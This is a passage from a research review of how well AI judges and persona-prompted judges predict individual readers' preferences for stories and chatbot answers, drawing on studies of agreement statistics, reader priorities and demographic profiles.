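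Fein and colleagues ran one experiment with individual readers. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and their reward model picked the best and worst for each premise. Then 46 British and American crowd workers compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people per pair. They chose the model's top-rated story 56.4% of the time, even though each pair had the widest gap in the model's ratings for that premise.

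The model would score higher against a majority vote. If 56.4% of readers agreed with the model on every pair, the majority of an 11-person panel would agree with it on about 67% of pairs. The drop from 78% to 56.4% could also have other causes. The crowd workers may have different tastes from the forum's users, and 64 stories by two related models may differ less in quality than stories by different people.

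### Judges that miss the average reader too

Some AI judges don't predict even the average reader's ratings well. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared an AI judge with people on 200 short stories. Writers on one Reddit forum wrote 100 of them, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the rest. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who wrote them.

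On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' ranged from 0.01 for surprise to 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), and was 0.23 for creativity. These figures are Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of stories and usually gives smaller numbers than the correlation measures used above.

The "average reader" score here is noisy because it rests on an average of only 2.21 ratings per story. If two readers' ratings correlate at 0.2, as they did for abstract paintings, even a judge with perfect knowledge of shared taste would reach a tau of only about 0.4. If they correlate at 0.1, the limit would be about 0.3. A tau of 0.23 is therefore weak, but not a near-total failure. Most of the volunteers were Italian speakers, and those who read the translations may have been rating different prose from what the judge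 scored.

Noise can't explain how the judge scored AI-written stories. It gave all 100 a perfect 5 for creativity, while the human-written stories averaged 4.90. The volunteers rated the two groups almost equally, at 3.27 and 3.16 respectively. Because the judge gave every AI story the same score, its scores can't rank those stories for a panel or an individual reader. The study tested only one judge, an older open model, so this may not apply to stronger ones.

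The judge's creativity scores also seem to measure something different from readers' scores. They correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and not at all with its scores for surprise, whereas readers' creativity ratings were closely tied to originality, novelty and surprise.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which examined whether judges agree with each other more than with people. Five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people independently rated each answer. The researchers then computed the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

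| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether it contained invented facts | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

On the first question, which had checkable requirements, a judge agreed with a person 88% as well as another person would. On the last two questions, the figures were only 66% and 58%, even though the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other. A team that used agreement between judges as evidence of quality would mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

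These correlations use individual raters as the target, and the researchers show how much the choice matters. Comparing the judges with the average of the three raters raises their correlation on the first question from 0.418 to 0.519. This makes the judges look better than people, who correlate with each other at 0.474. If two people correlate at $\rho$ and a judge correlates with one person at $r$, its correlation with the average of $n$ people is

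$$r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}} = 0.418\sqrt{\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.474}} \approx 0.519$$

To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues set one rater aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

On this fairer test, the researchers asked whether combining more judges would help. For the task question, two judges together were enough to beat the person set aside. For the other two questions, they estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of the person. Converted to correlations, the estimates are 0.43 for judges against 0.44 for a person on invented facts, and 0.40 against 0.43 on language. The judges fall further short of the correlation of about 0.73 that a judge would reach on both questions if it captured shared opinion perfectly.

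The study doesn't isolate taste, since raters judged whether answers contained invented facts and may have disagreed because they couldn't check. On a second dataset, of medical advice in three Indian languages, the correlation between judges and people averaged only 0.09, and the recent GPT-5.5 reached 0.12. But that dataset pools its annotators, so nobody can tell whether the judges did poorly or the people disagreed with each other just as much.

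### Averages that hide groups

The same problem appeared earlier in research on offensive and unsafe content. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), models' ratings of offensive language correlated at 0.47 to 0.85 with the average or majority label. On three datasets, the models matched the panel more closely than individual annotators matched the rest of the panel. This is an easy standard to beat, because one annotator's ratings are a poor predictor of the others'.

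A judge can match an overall average and still miss differences between groups. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports in a single sentence that Movva and colleagues found GPT-4's safety ratings aligned reasonably well with people's, but that the alignment differed significantly between demographic groups. Such differences are hard to establish when each group has few annotators.

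Later results are mixed. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with people on four tasks and found no clear lean toward any gender, race or level of education. When a model agreed significantly more with one group than another, the probabilities of agreement were only between 0.46 and 0.55. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the task mattered more than demographics. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a small model rated the safety of AI-generated images. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.024 with the ratings of specific demographic groups when it had no information about the rater, and 0.23 when it was told the group.

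A judge that favors no group can still be wrong for a large minority within every group. Suppose 60% of women and 60% of men prefer a ghost story to another story. A judge that picks the ghost story shows no gender bias but is wrong for 40% of each group. Comparing groups can therefore miss the disagreement between individual annotators that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2024.

### Newer models against individual coders

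The strongest evidence that recent models can stand in for a person comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated the text-labelling step of 14 published studies, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a text discusses taxes. Thirteen models released between May 2024 and April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently labelled the same texts using the same written instructions.

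The comparison here is with one coder at a time and uses Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance as Cohen's kappa does. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their alpha with each other was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with the humans of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the humans' alpha was 0.28 and the models' was between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

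Models also did worse on texts that divided people. The researchers compared the models' labels with those of one coder. In the seven studies with higher agreement, models matched that coder on 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed and 66% where they disagreed. In the remaining studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more with each other on the contested texts.

When three coders choosing between two labels disagree, they always split two to one. The 66% for contested texts means that the models matched the majority in such splits about two thirds of the time. A judge that always matched the majority would have scored 100%, so these models did not reliably side with the majority against a dissenter. They were uncertain about roughly the same texts as people were.

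Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unclear instructions. When they wrote more precise rules for one study, the humans' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The alphas of several recent models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64, while those of two of the weaker models fell. Clearer rules help when coders are judging what a text discusses, because they are all trying to measure the same thing.

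The task closest to an aesthetic judgment was deciding whether a text used emotive rhetoric. The human coders agreed on it no better than chance (alpha of −0.02). Precise rules might raise that figure as well, and a publisher could similarly tell readers to prefer whichever story has the stronger twist. Readers and judges would probably agree more often, but the readers would then be applying the publisher's rule instead of reporting which story they liked.

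## How readers differ from one another

This report has so far described private taste as a single number, such as the extra 0.9 that Ana gives a ghost story. To predict Ana's choices between new stories, a judge has to learn what produces that number. One explanation is that readers notice much the same qualities in a story but care about them to different degrees.

Suppose Ana and another reader, Ben, agree that the ghost story deserves 4 out of 5 for suspense and 1 for humor, while the comic story deserves 1 for suspense and 5 for humor. Ana weights suspense at 70% and humor at 30%, so she gives the ghost story 3.1 overall and the comic story 2.2. Ben weights suspense at 30% and humor at 70%, so he gives them 1.9 and 3.8. They prefer different stories even though they agree on how suspenseful and funny each one is.

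Ben might instead find nothing suspenseful in the ghost story. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perception, which is how someone sees a text's qualities, from prioritization, which is how much each quality counts for them. If readers differ only in prioritization, one judge can score each text's qualities once for everybody and then learn a short list of weights per reader. If they also differ in perception, the judge has to learn how each reader sees those qualities, such as how suspenseful Ben finds a text.

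Readers sometimes disagree about what the task is. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of split preferences between chatbot answers and found many requests vague enough for two answers to address different, equally valid interpretations. Other splits came from formatting, refusals, and errors that are hard to detect or that annotators weigh differently. Disagreement over bullet points seems to reflect different priorities, while disagreement over an error that only one annotator notices reflects a difference in perception.

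### One model per reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, built a separate model of each reader's preferences. They combined five public collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and used software to measure 17 features of every story. These included sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how positive the mood is, and how predictable a language model finds the words. They started from a weighted sum:

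$$U_j(x) = \sum_{f=1}^{17} w_{jf}\, x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is the story's value on feature $f$, $w_{jf}$ is how much reader $j$ cares about that feature, and $U_j(x)$ is how much the reader should like the story.

Marco and colleagues fitted a more flexible model than a weighted sum. For each reader, they added up the marks for each story, paired stories with different totals, and subtracted one story's features from the other's. They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict from those differences which story the reader had marked higher. The random forests predicted held-out pairs better than logistic regression, which is the direct version of the weighted sum. Marco and colleagues show these results in a chart and give no accuracy figure in the text, so it is unclear how much of a reader's taste the 17 features capture.

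The small amount of data per reader is a further limit. In one collection, each reader rated 13 stories. These make up to 78 pairs, but 13 stories are too few to estimate reliably how much each of 17 features matters to a reader.

Marco and colleagues then measured how much each feature helped each reader's random forest, and used these importances to sort the readers into two clusters. In the cluster of mostly lay readers, sentence length, grammatical complexity, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more, while in the cluster of mostly experts, variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood did.

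Importance scores are never negative, so a reader who loves gloomy stories and one who hates them could both have a high score for mood. To find the direction of each group's preference, the researchers looked at the stories it preferred. Experts tended to prefer stories by people, which were less cheerful. In one collection, the average mood score was 0.05 for a novelist's texts and 0.78 for GPT-4's.

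The share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI story varied enormously between collections:

| Readers | Texts by people | Texts by AI | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | One small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 creative writing students | Five parodies | Twelve chatbots, strong and weak | 23.0% |
| 6 literary critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
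| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues attribute these conflicting results largely to differences between readers. But everything else in the table varies too. The business students compared AI writing with ordinary synopses of about 80 words, and the experts in the last row compared it with some of the best short fiction in print. The 23% for the creative writing students combines results for GPT-4, which outscored the human writers on most criteria, with those for much weaker chatbots.

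The scoring differed too. Readers filled in a rubric and the researchers added up the marks, rather than asking readers which story they liked. The critics' rubric covered originality and narrative voice, while the business students' covered readability, understandability and creativity. Some of what looks like a reader's priority may therefore come from the rubric.

One pattern in the clusters does suggest a real difference between types of reader. Most of the crowd workers in the fifth collection, who rated stories by older AI systems, fell into the same cluster as the business students, although they had read different texts and used a different rubric. The two groups of experts also mostly clustered together. However, both lay collections used older and weaker AI models, so differences in the texts rather than the readers could explain this pattern.

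### Experts and general readers on the same texts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) avoided most of this problem by using one design for both expert and general readers. Three chatbots and writers from leading creative writing programs wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Without knowing who wrote them, 28 of those writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts. The writers never judged their own work.

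When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples alone, expert and general readers disagreed about writing quality. The paper's odds ratios imply that experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. So the type of reader matters, but far less than the gap between 2.2% and 57.6% suggests.

The experts' preference also depended on how the AI was trained. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, experts chose its excerpts 58% of the time and general readers 70%. An AI judge that had learned that experts dislike AI writing would have mispredicted the experts' overall preference on these excerpts.

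The average profile of general readers is a poor guide to what any one of them will choose, because they barely agree with each other. Cohen's kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers, which implies that two general readers agreed on roughly 55% of pairs.

The reasons readers gave for their choices fit the clusters that Marco and colleagues found. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), analyzed short written explanations from 28 experts and 131 lay judges. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organization, and often praised writing as easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. However, the reasons people give after making a choice may not be what caused it.

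It is also unclear whether experts and general readers notice different things or care about different things. Experts were much less likely to choose an excerpt that detection software scored as AI-written, and clichés and similar features of style explained about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalize such excerpts. They may have missed the clichés, or noticed them and not minded. Anyone building a personal judge would need to know which, because a reader who hasn't noticed clichés may start to mind them once someone points them out.

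### Do people see the same qualities?

The weighted-sum model uses the same 17 measurements for every reader, so any difference between readers has to show up as a difference in weights. It therefore cannot show whether readers perceive the qualities differently. Testing that requires asking the judges or readers themselves about each quality.

Cao and colleagues tested 21 AI judges on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, in separate requests, picked the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor or factual accuracy. The researchers excluded two small judges that mostly picked whichever answer came second. Among the other 19, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

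In one pair of answers recommending home workouts, eight judges preferred answer A and eleven preferred answer B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found A more insightful. The judges seem to disagree about whether specificity or insight matters more.

The 85.9% agreement on attributes overstates how much the judges see alike. Each judge compared every attribute twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the figure counts only attributes on which each judge's two verdicts matched. That leaves 22% of the possible comparisons. Each judge made the overall choice only once, so it had no such filter. With a single reading for both attributes and overall choices, judges agreed on 76.5% of the former and 76.7% of the latter across all pairs, so the advantage for attributes disappeared. By this measure, judges that chose different winners agreed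 on 69.5% of attribute comparisons, still well above the 50% expected from random answers.

Agreement was also weaker on some of the attributes that best predicted the judges' choices. Judges that chose different winners agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer contained more hallucinations (invented facts), but only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 68.4% on which answer had the better strategy. They almost always agreed on verbosity, which is easy to judge from an answer's length.

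To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each judge's own choices, using the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_j + \sum_k w_{jk} d_{jk})}}$$

Here $d_{jk}$ is +1 if judge $j$ consistently finds more of attribute $k$ in answer A, −1 if it consistently finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent verdict. The weight of that attribute is $w_{jk}$, and $b_j$ is the judge's general lean toward A or B. The fitted formula predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Fits to separate halves of the data gave nearly the same weights for a given judge, but the weights of two different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. One Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

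Two further tests show that priorities are only part of the explanation. The first looked at pairs of judges that had both settled at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. These pairs chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 26% across the whole collection. So judges that agree on the attributes usually choose the same winner, though different priorities or inconsistency can still lead them to different choices.

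In the second test, the researchers swapped parts of the fitted formula between judges. Replacing a judge's weights with another model's lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, while replacing its attribute verdicts lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two swaps are not equally large changes, so the figures do not measure the relative importance of perception (the verdicts) and priorities (the weights). The figures do show that perception is not the same for all judges.

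### Human readers

Seven people took a small version of the same test, with 21 pairs of answers. They agreed with each other on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. However, the researchers had selected pairs on which AI judges disagreed and whose differences were easy to inspect, and they asked about only two or three attributes per pair. The raters also gave their overall choice first, which may have influenced their attribute comparisons. The test shows that people can agree on how two answers differ in particular attributes while disagreeing about which answer is better, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

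On short stories, a test with a similar structure gave a very different result. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories of about 500 words. Both stories in a pair came from the same premise and from models by the same company. The students chose the better story overall and also said which story had more of five qualities:

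| Question | Two readers agree |
|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% |
| Provoking emotion | 54.1% |
| Engagement | 53.3% |
| Authenticity | 52.5% |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% |
| Overall preference | 51.9% |

Guessing would produce 50%. Apart from empathy, the readers agreed about the qualities hardly more than they agreed about which story was better.

Readers' inconsistency in their own choices could lower all of these figures. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices. If these students were as inconsistent, two of them with identical perceptions would agree on only about 68% of pairs. The students actually agreed even less often.

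The two tests probably gave different results because they asked about different kinds of quality. Anyone can check which workout plan names more exercises, but asking which story is more engaging is close to asking which one the reader liked. A judge could therefore use one measure of specificity for everyone, but it would probably have to learn what each reader finds engaging. Some of the students' answers about the stories may also have been random, because the stories were very similar in quality and the students could not answer "about the same".

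The paper argues that the students weighted the qualities differently. Formulas fitted to each student's choices put most of the weight on engagement and authenticity for two students and spread it more evenly for two others. For six of the seven students, the quality that best matched their overall choice agreed with it at a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which random answers would not produce. But readers might have called a story more engaging and authentic because they already liked it more. No reader saw the same story twice, so the data cannot show whether the weights would stay the same on another day.

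Readers sometimes use the same word for a quality and draw opposite conclusions from it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) grouped readers by what they understood kitsch to mean, then had them judge which of two stories, one by a person and one by AI, was kitschier and which was more enjoyable. Readers who defined kitsch as bad art preferred the AI story 90.7% of the time when they found the human one kitschier, and 28.6% of the time when they found the AI one kitschier. Readers who associated kitsch with fluency showed the opposite pattern, preferring the AI story 52% of the time when they found the human one kitschier and 80% of the time when they found the AI one kitschier.

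The groups defined kitsch differently, so they may not have been seeing the same quality, even though kitsch looks like one quality that counts in a story's favor for some readers and against it for others. For someone who thinks kitsch means bad art, calling a story kitschy is nearly the same as disliking it. A personal judge that scored stories for kitsch would need the reader's own definition of the word.

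### Changing only the weights

If priorities are a large part of taste, a judge should improve when the weights on its attribute verdicts change, even if the verdicts stay the same. Cao and colleagues kept each AI judge's verdicts fixed and learned new weights for each dataset from three quarters of its labels. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

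The labels came from human votes, AI judges and benchmark answer keys, depending on the dataset. The gain therefore shows that a judge can adapt to the standard behind a dataset, but not that it can adapt to one person. Those standards can be nearly opposite, since always picking the longer answer would match 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another.

The method needs a fair number of labels. In one comparison of four judges, two did slightly worse with 32 labels per dataset than with no adaptation, while all four improved with 256, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. In another experiment with nine judges, the gains leveled off after 128 to 256 labels. Adapting to a single reader might take fewer, because one person's priorities may be more uniform than those behind a large dataset, but the study did not test this.

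Changing the weights cannot help if the judge rates one text higher on every quality. The study of psychological depth shows how this can happen. Its AI judge scored each story on the five qualities, and the researchers averaged the scores. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. The judge gave that story the higher average in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while the readers chose it 55.2% of the time.

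The judge also favored the reasoning model's story on most of the individual qualities. When it marks one story higher on all five, any positive weights favor that story, so reweighting cannot match a reader who preferred the other. To match that reader, the judge would have to mark the five qualities differently or mark additional ones. It tended to give higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, which suggests that it was partly responding to surface style.

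### Rankings from single users

Another way to look for private taste is to compare one person's ranking of AI models with everyone's. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) does this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, read answers from two AI models and pick the better one. The study selected the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They had asked an average of about 59 different questions each, and the dataset covers 20 models.

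The researchers ranked the models for each user in two ways. Elo starts every model at 1,000 points and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote. Bradley-Terry fits scores to all of the user's votes at once. The researchers then correlated each user's ranking with the ranking based on everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley-Terry.

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global ranking is a poor guide for most users. They suspect the Bradley-Terry figure is closer to the truth, because Elo may smooth individual preferences toward the average. But each user's Elo scores use only that user's votes and start from the same 1,000 points for every model, so any similarity to the global ranking must come from the votes, not the calculation.

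The low Bradley-Terry figure more likely comes from using the method on so few votes. If a user sees a model once and prefers its answer, Elo moves the model from 1,000 to 1,016, assuming its opponent also had 1,000. Under Bradley-Terry, a model that has won every vote has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits the wins slightly better. Its final score depends on the software's settings, and it can rank above a model that won eight votes out of ten.

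Even the 0.43 could come mostly from chance. Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes give about 118 appearances, or roughly six per model. With six votes, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 20 percentage points. A user with 59 votes has also seen at most 31% of the 190 possible pairs of models.

Now suppose that every user has exactly the same taste, and that the models' true win rates run evenly from 25% to 75%, which is a standard deviation of about 14 points. The expected correlation between one user's observed win rates and the true ones is

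$$\frac{0.14}{\sqrt{0.14^2 + 0.20^2}} \approx 0.6$$

A user with no private taste who cast only 25 votes would have a correlation of about 0.43. If the true win rates ran only from 35% to 65%, the correlation would be about 0.4 even with 59 votes. Users with no private taste could therefore produce correlations close to the ones in the study.

The study's confidence intervals describe the average across the 115 users, which is estimated precisely (0.39 to 0.48 under Elo), but they don't show how reliable any one user's ranking is. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two resulting rankings would measure that reliability. If the halves agreed no better with each other than with the global ranking, there would be little evidence that individual users' tastes differ from the majority's.

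The users probably differ in some ways. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a model to predict a user's ratings from the topics and writing style of their questions. Its average error was 35% lower under Elo and 12% lower under Bradley-Terry than that of a baseline that predicted the same average ratings for everyone. However, they tested it on only 18 users and chose its design based on its performance on those same users, so the true gain is probably smaller.

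Different rankings wouldn't necessarily mean different tastes, because each user voted only on answers to their own questions. A programmer who asks about code and a novelist who asks about plots could agree about every answer they both read and still rank the models differently.

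## Judges prompted with a description of the person

The easiest way to make a judge take one reader into account is to describe that reader in the prompt. For example, a publisher could write that Ana is a 34-year-old nurse from Spain and ask which of two stories she would prefer. This kind of judge, called a persona-prompted judge, needs no extra training and no record of Ana's past choices, so it can be used even for someone who has never rated anything.

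Most studies describe people by demographic facts. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, used prompts that list a person's gender, race, age range, education level and political affiliation and ask how such a person would rate the toxicity of a comment. Other researchers word the request differently. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) sorts the prompts of 47 earlier papers by how they assign the model the role and which words signal the person's background.

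To test such a judge, researchers need people who have both described themselves and chosen between two texts. They give the model a person's description and the two texts, and count its verdict as correct only if it matches that person's choice.

### GPT-4 on four tests

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) checked whether the verdicts of persona-prompted judges matched those of real people. Developers of personalized chatbots were already using such judges to grade their systems. They tested four models, which newer ones have since surpassed. GPT-4 had the highest average score, and guessing would score 50% on every test.

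| Test | What the judge had to pick | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | The comment that the described person wrote | 94.6% | Not possible |
| PRISM conversations | The chatbot answer that the user rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| Opinion surveys | The person's answer to a two-option question | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathy essays | The essay that the described person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

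(The paper's caption credits the comparison without profiles to another model, Command R+, but the figures with profiles match GPT-4's.)

The 94.6% measures reading comprehension, because nobody in the Reddit test expressed a preference. The dataset's creators wanted to know whether models can work out personal facts from what people write. For example, someone who remembers coming home from school and watching *Twin Peaks*, which aired in 1990 and 1991, is probably in their late forties. A judge given the profile of a 47-year-old can match it to that comment by working out the dates. Dong and colleagues compare the task to textual entailment, or checking whether one text follows from another. It is like telling a judge that Ana is a fan of ghost stories and then asking whether she wrote "I love ghost stories".

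Only the PRISM test involves choosing between AI answers. PRISM collects conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored their answers. Dong and colleagues took about 1,000 pairs of answers, leaving out refusals and pairs whose scores differed by 10 points or less on a 100-point scale. GPT-4 beat guessing by 22.8 points with the profile and by 18.5 without it. Most of that gain came from spotting the answer that people in general would prefer, and the nine facts in the profile added about four points.

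The survey test covered 15 questions, with about 200 respondents each. The profile added six points, but a judge that always picked the more popular answer to each question might have done as well. If the questions split 65 to 35 on average, that judge would score 65%, more than GPT-4 did with ten facts about each respondent. Dong and colleagues don't make this comparison.

The essays were responses to news articles that researchers had picked to arouse empathy. Dong and colleagues suspect such articles are so negative that most people respond in much the same way. The profiles for this test included scores on five personality traits, but the scores did not help much.

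### Persona sparsity and the certainty threshold

Dong and colleagues attribute the low scores to persona sparsity, their term for a description that lacks the information needed to predict the person's preference. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in guessing which drinks they like. Similarly, Ana's profile could be accurate but unrelated to her taste in stories.

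As a remedy, they had the model rate its own certainty from 1 to 100. The instructions reserve the lowest scores for profiles with little relevant evidence and scores above 80 for direct, explicit evidence. The researchers used a threshold of 80 to separate high-certainty verdicts from the rest.

| Test | GPT-4's high-certainty verdicts | Correct among those | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
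| PRISM conversations | 120 of 991 (12%) | 90% | 70% |
| Opinion surveys | 480 of 3,015 (16%) | 80% | 60% |
| Empathy essays | 4 of 506 (1%) | 4 of 4 | 59% |

The threshold picks out the easier items without making any verdict more accurate, and it leaves a researcher with no trustworthy verdict for 88% of the PRISM pairs. This may be acceptable for comparing two chatbots, where a sample of reliable verdicts is enough. The threshold is less useful for predicting what Ana will choose, because the judge would usually have to abstain.

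High certainty also doesn't always mean that the profile was informative. Dong and colleagues cut the profile down to one fact, the person's religion. On the surveys, GPT-4's high-certainty verdicts fell from 480 to 10, as expected if certainty depends on the evidence in the profile. On PRISM they fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of the 92 were still correct. Dong and colleagues explain that many PRISM pairs contain one answer that is plainly better whoever the user is. On those pairs, high certainty reflects strong shared taste, which a consensus judge could have predicted too.

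A certainty threshold of 80 means different things for different models. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty on 2,890 of 2,992 survey answers and was right on about 57% of those, while Command R+ reported high certainty on only two.

### Strangers with the same profile

A low score could mean that the model reads profiles badly or that the profiles contain too little information. To find out which, Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the survey items to 30 American crowd workers, with three workers per item. The workers saw the same profile as the model and guessed how that person had answered. Their majority answer was right on 63.3% of items, and GPT-4 was right on 62.3%. With 300 items, chance alone could move either figure by more than five points, so the one-point difference doesn't show that either did better.

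Combining three workers' guesses improved their accuracy. A single worker was right 59.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4. GPT-4 also did better on high-certainty items, getting 38 of 48 right against the workers' 30 of 42, but these samples are too small to show a real difference. Two workers given the same profile agreed on about 60% of items. Dong and colleagues call this reasonably high consistency, although coin flipping would produce 50% agreement.

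The tie suggests that the profile was the main limit. But 63% may not be the most anyone could get from the profile, because the model and the workers may rely on the same stereotypes. A model trained on thousands of real respondents might find connections that neither uses. The survey respondents also answered only once, so nobody knows how often they would repeat their own answers.

### Later tests on PRISM

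Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, reran Dong and colleagues' prompt on a harder subset of PRISM. They kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini classified as open to personalization, and only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. The test covered 378 users and three sizes of Llama model.

| Judge | Without profile | With demographic profile |
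|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% |

Each figure could be off by about 1.2 points. The profile helped the smallest model a little and made no clear difference to the largest. Scores are this low partly because the selection removed the pairs on which AI judges agree, and with them most of what a judge gets right through shared taste. The remaining pairs are closer to a test of private taste, and the demographic facts were almost no help on them. None of these models is close to the strongest of 2026, which might make better use of a profile.

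A persona-prompted judge can also reward the appearance of personalization. In *APM* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored these answers higher than ordinary ones. Giving the judge a profile of the user reduced the difference but didn't remove it. A developer who uses such a judge to grade a chatbot could mistake a familiar tone for knowledge of the user.

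### Do demographic facts help at all?

Beck and colleagues tried demographic prompts with 17 models on seven datasets, two of which recorded the real profile of each annotator. On those two, they compared the models' labels with individual annotators' labels on five-point scales. InstructGPT and OPT-IML were the two best models. Adding the profile raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment, and OPT-IML's from 42% to 45% and from 28% to 32%. Most of the other models did no better than random guessing, with or without a profile.

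Adding the profiles changed far more verdicts than it corrected. For one small model, it changed over 80% of the labels on some data. Across the experiments, Beck and colleagues found no significant link between how much the labels changed and how much accuracy improved. Rewording the instructions while keeping the same profile changed up to 35% of OPT-IML's labels. A judge may therefore give Ana and Ben different verdicts without responding to any real difference between them.

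Later studies tested which facts about the person to include. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available attributes with five small open models on five tasks and measured agreement by kappa. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three attributes. Mistral's kappa, for instance, rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five did best with no profile, and adding race cut Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

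Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that too many attributes hurt, but part of this pattern comes from how they compared the prompts. For each number of attributes, they plotted the best score of any combination. With eight attributes there are 28 possible pairs and 56 possible triples but only one full set, so pairs and triples had many more chances to score well by luck. Choosing the best combination on one set of annotators and testing it on another would avoid this problem. Luck can't explain the politeness results, though, because the profiles lowered agreement there.

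Profiles can also push a judge toward a stereotype. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with groups of annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness, using the full spread of each group's ratings rather than a single label. Without a profile, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

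One example is a profane Reddit comment about laws that tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. Prompted with the profile of a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". It treated women as one type of reader, although the four women disagreed with each other more than the four men who rated the same comment did.

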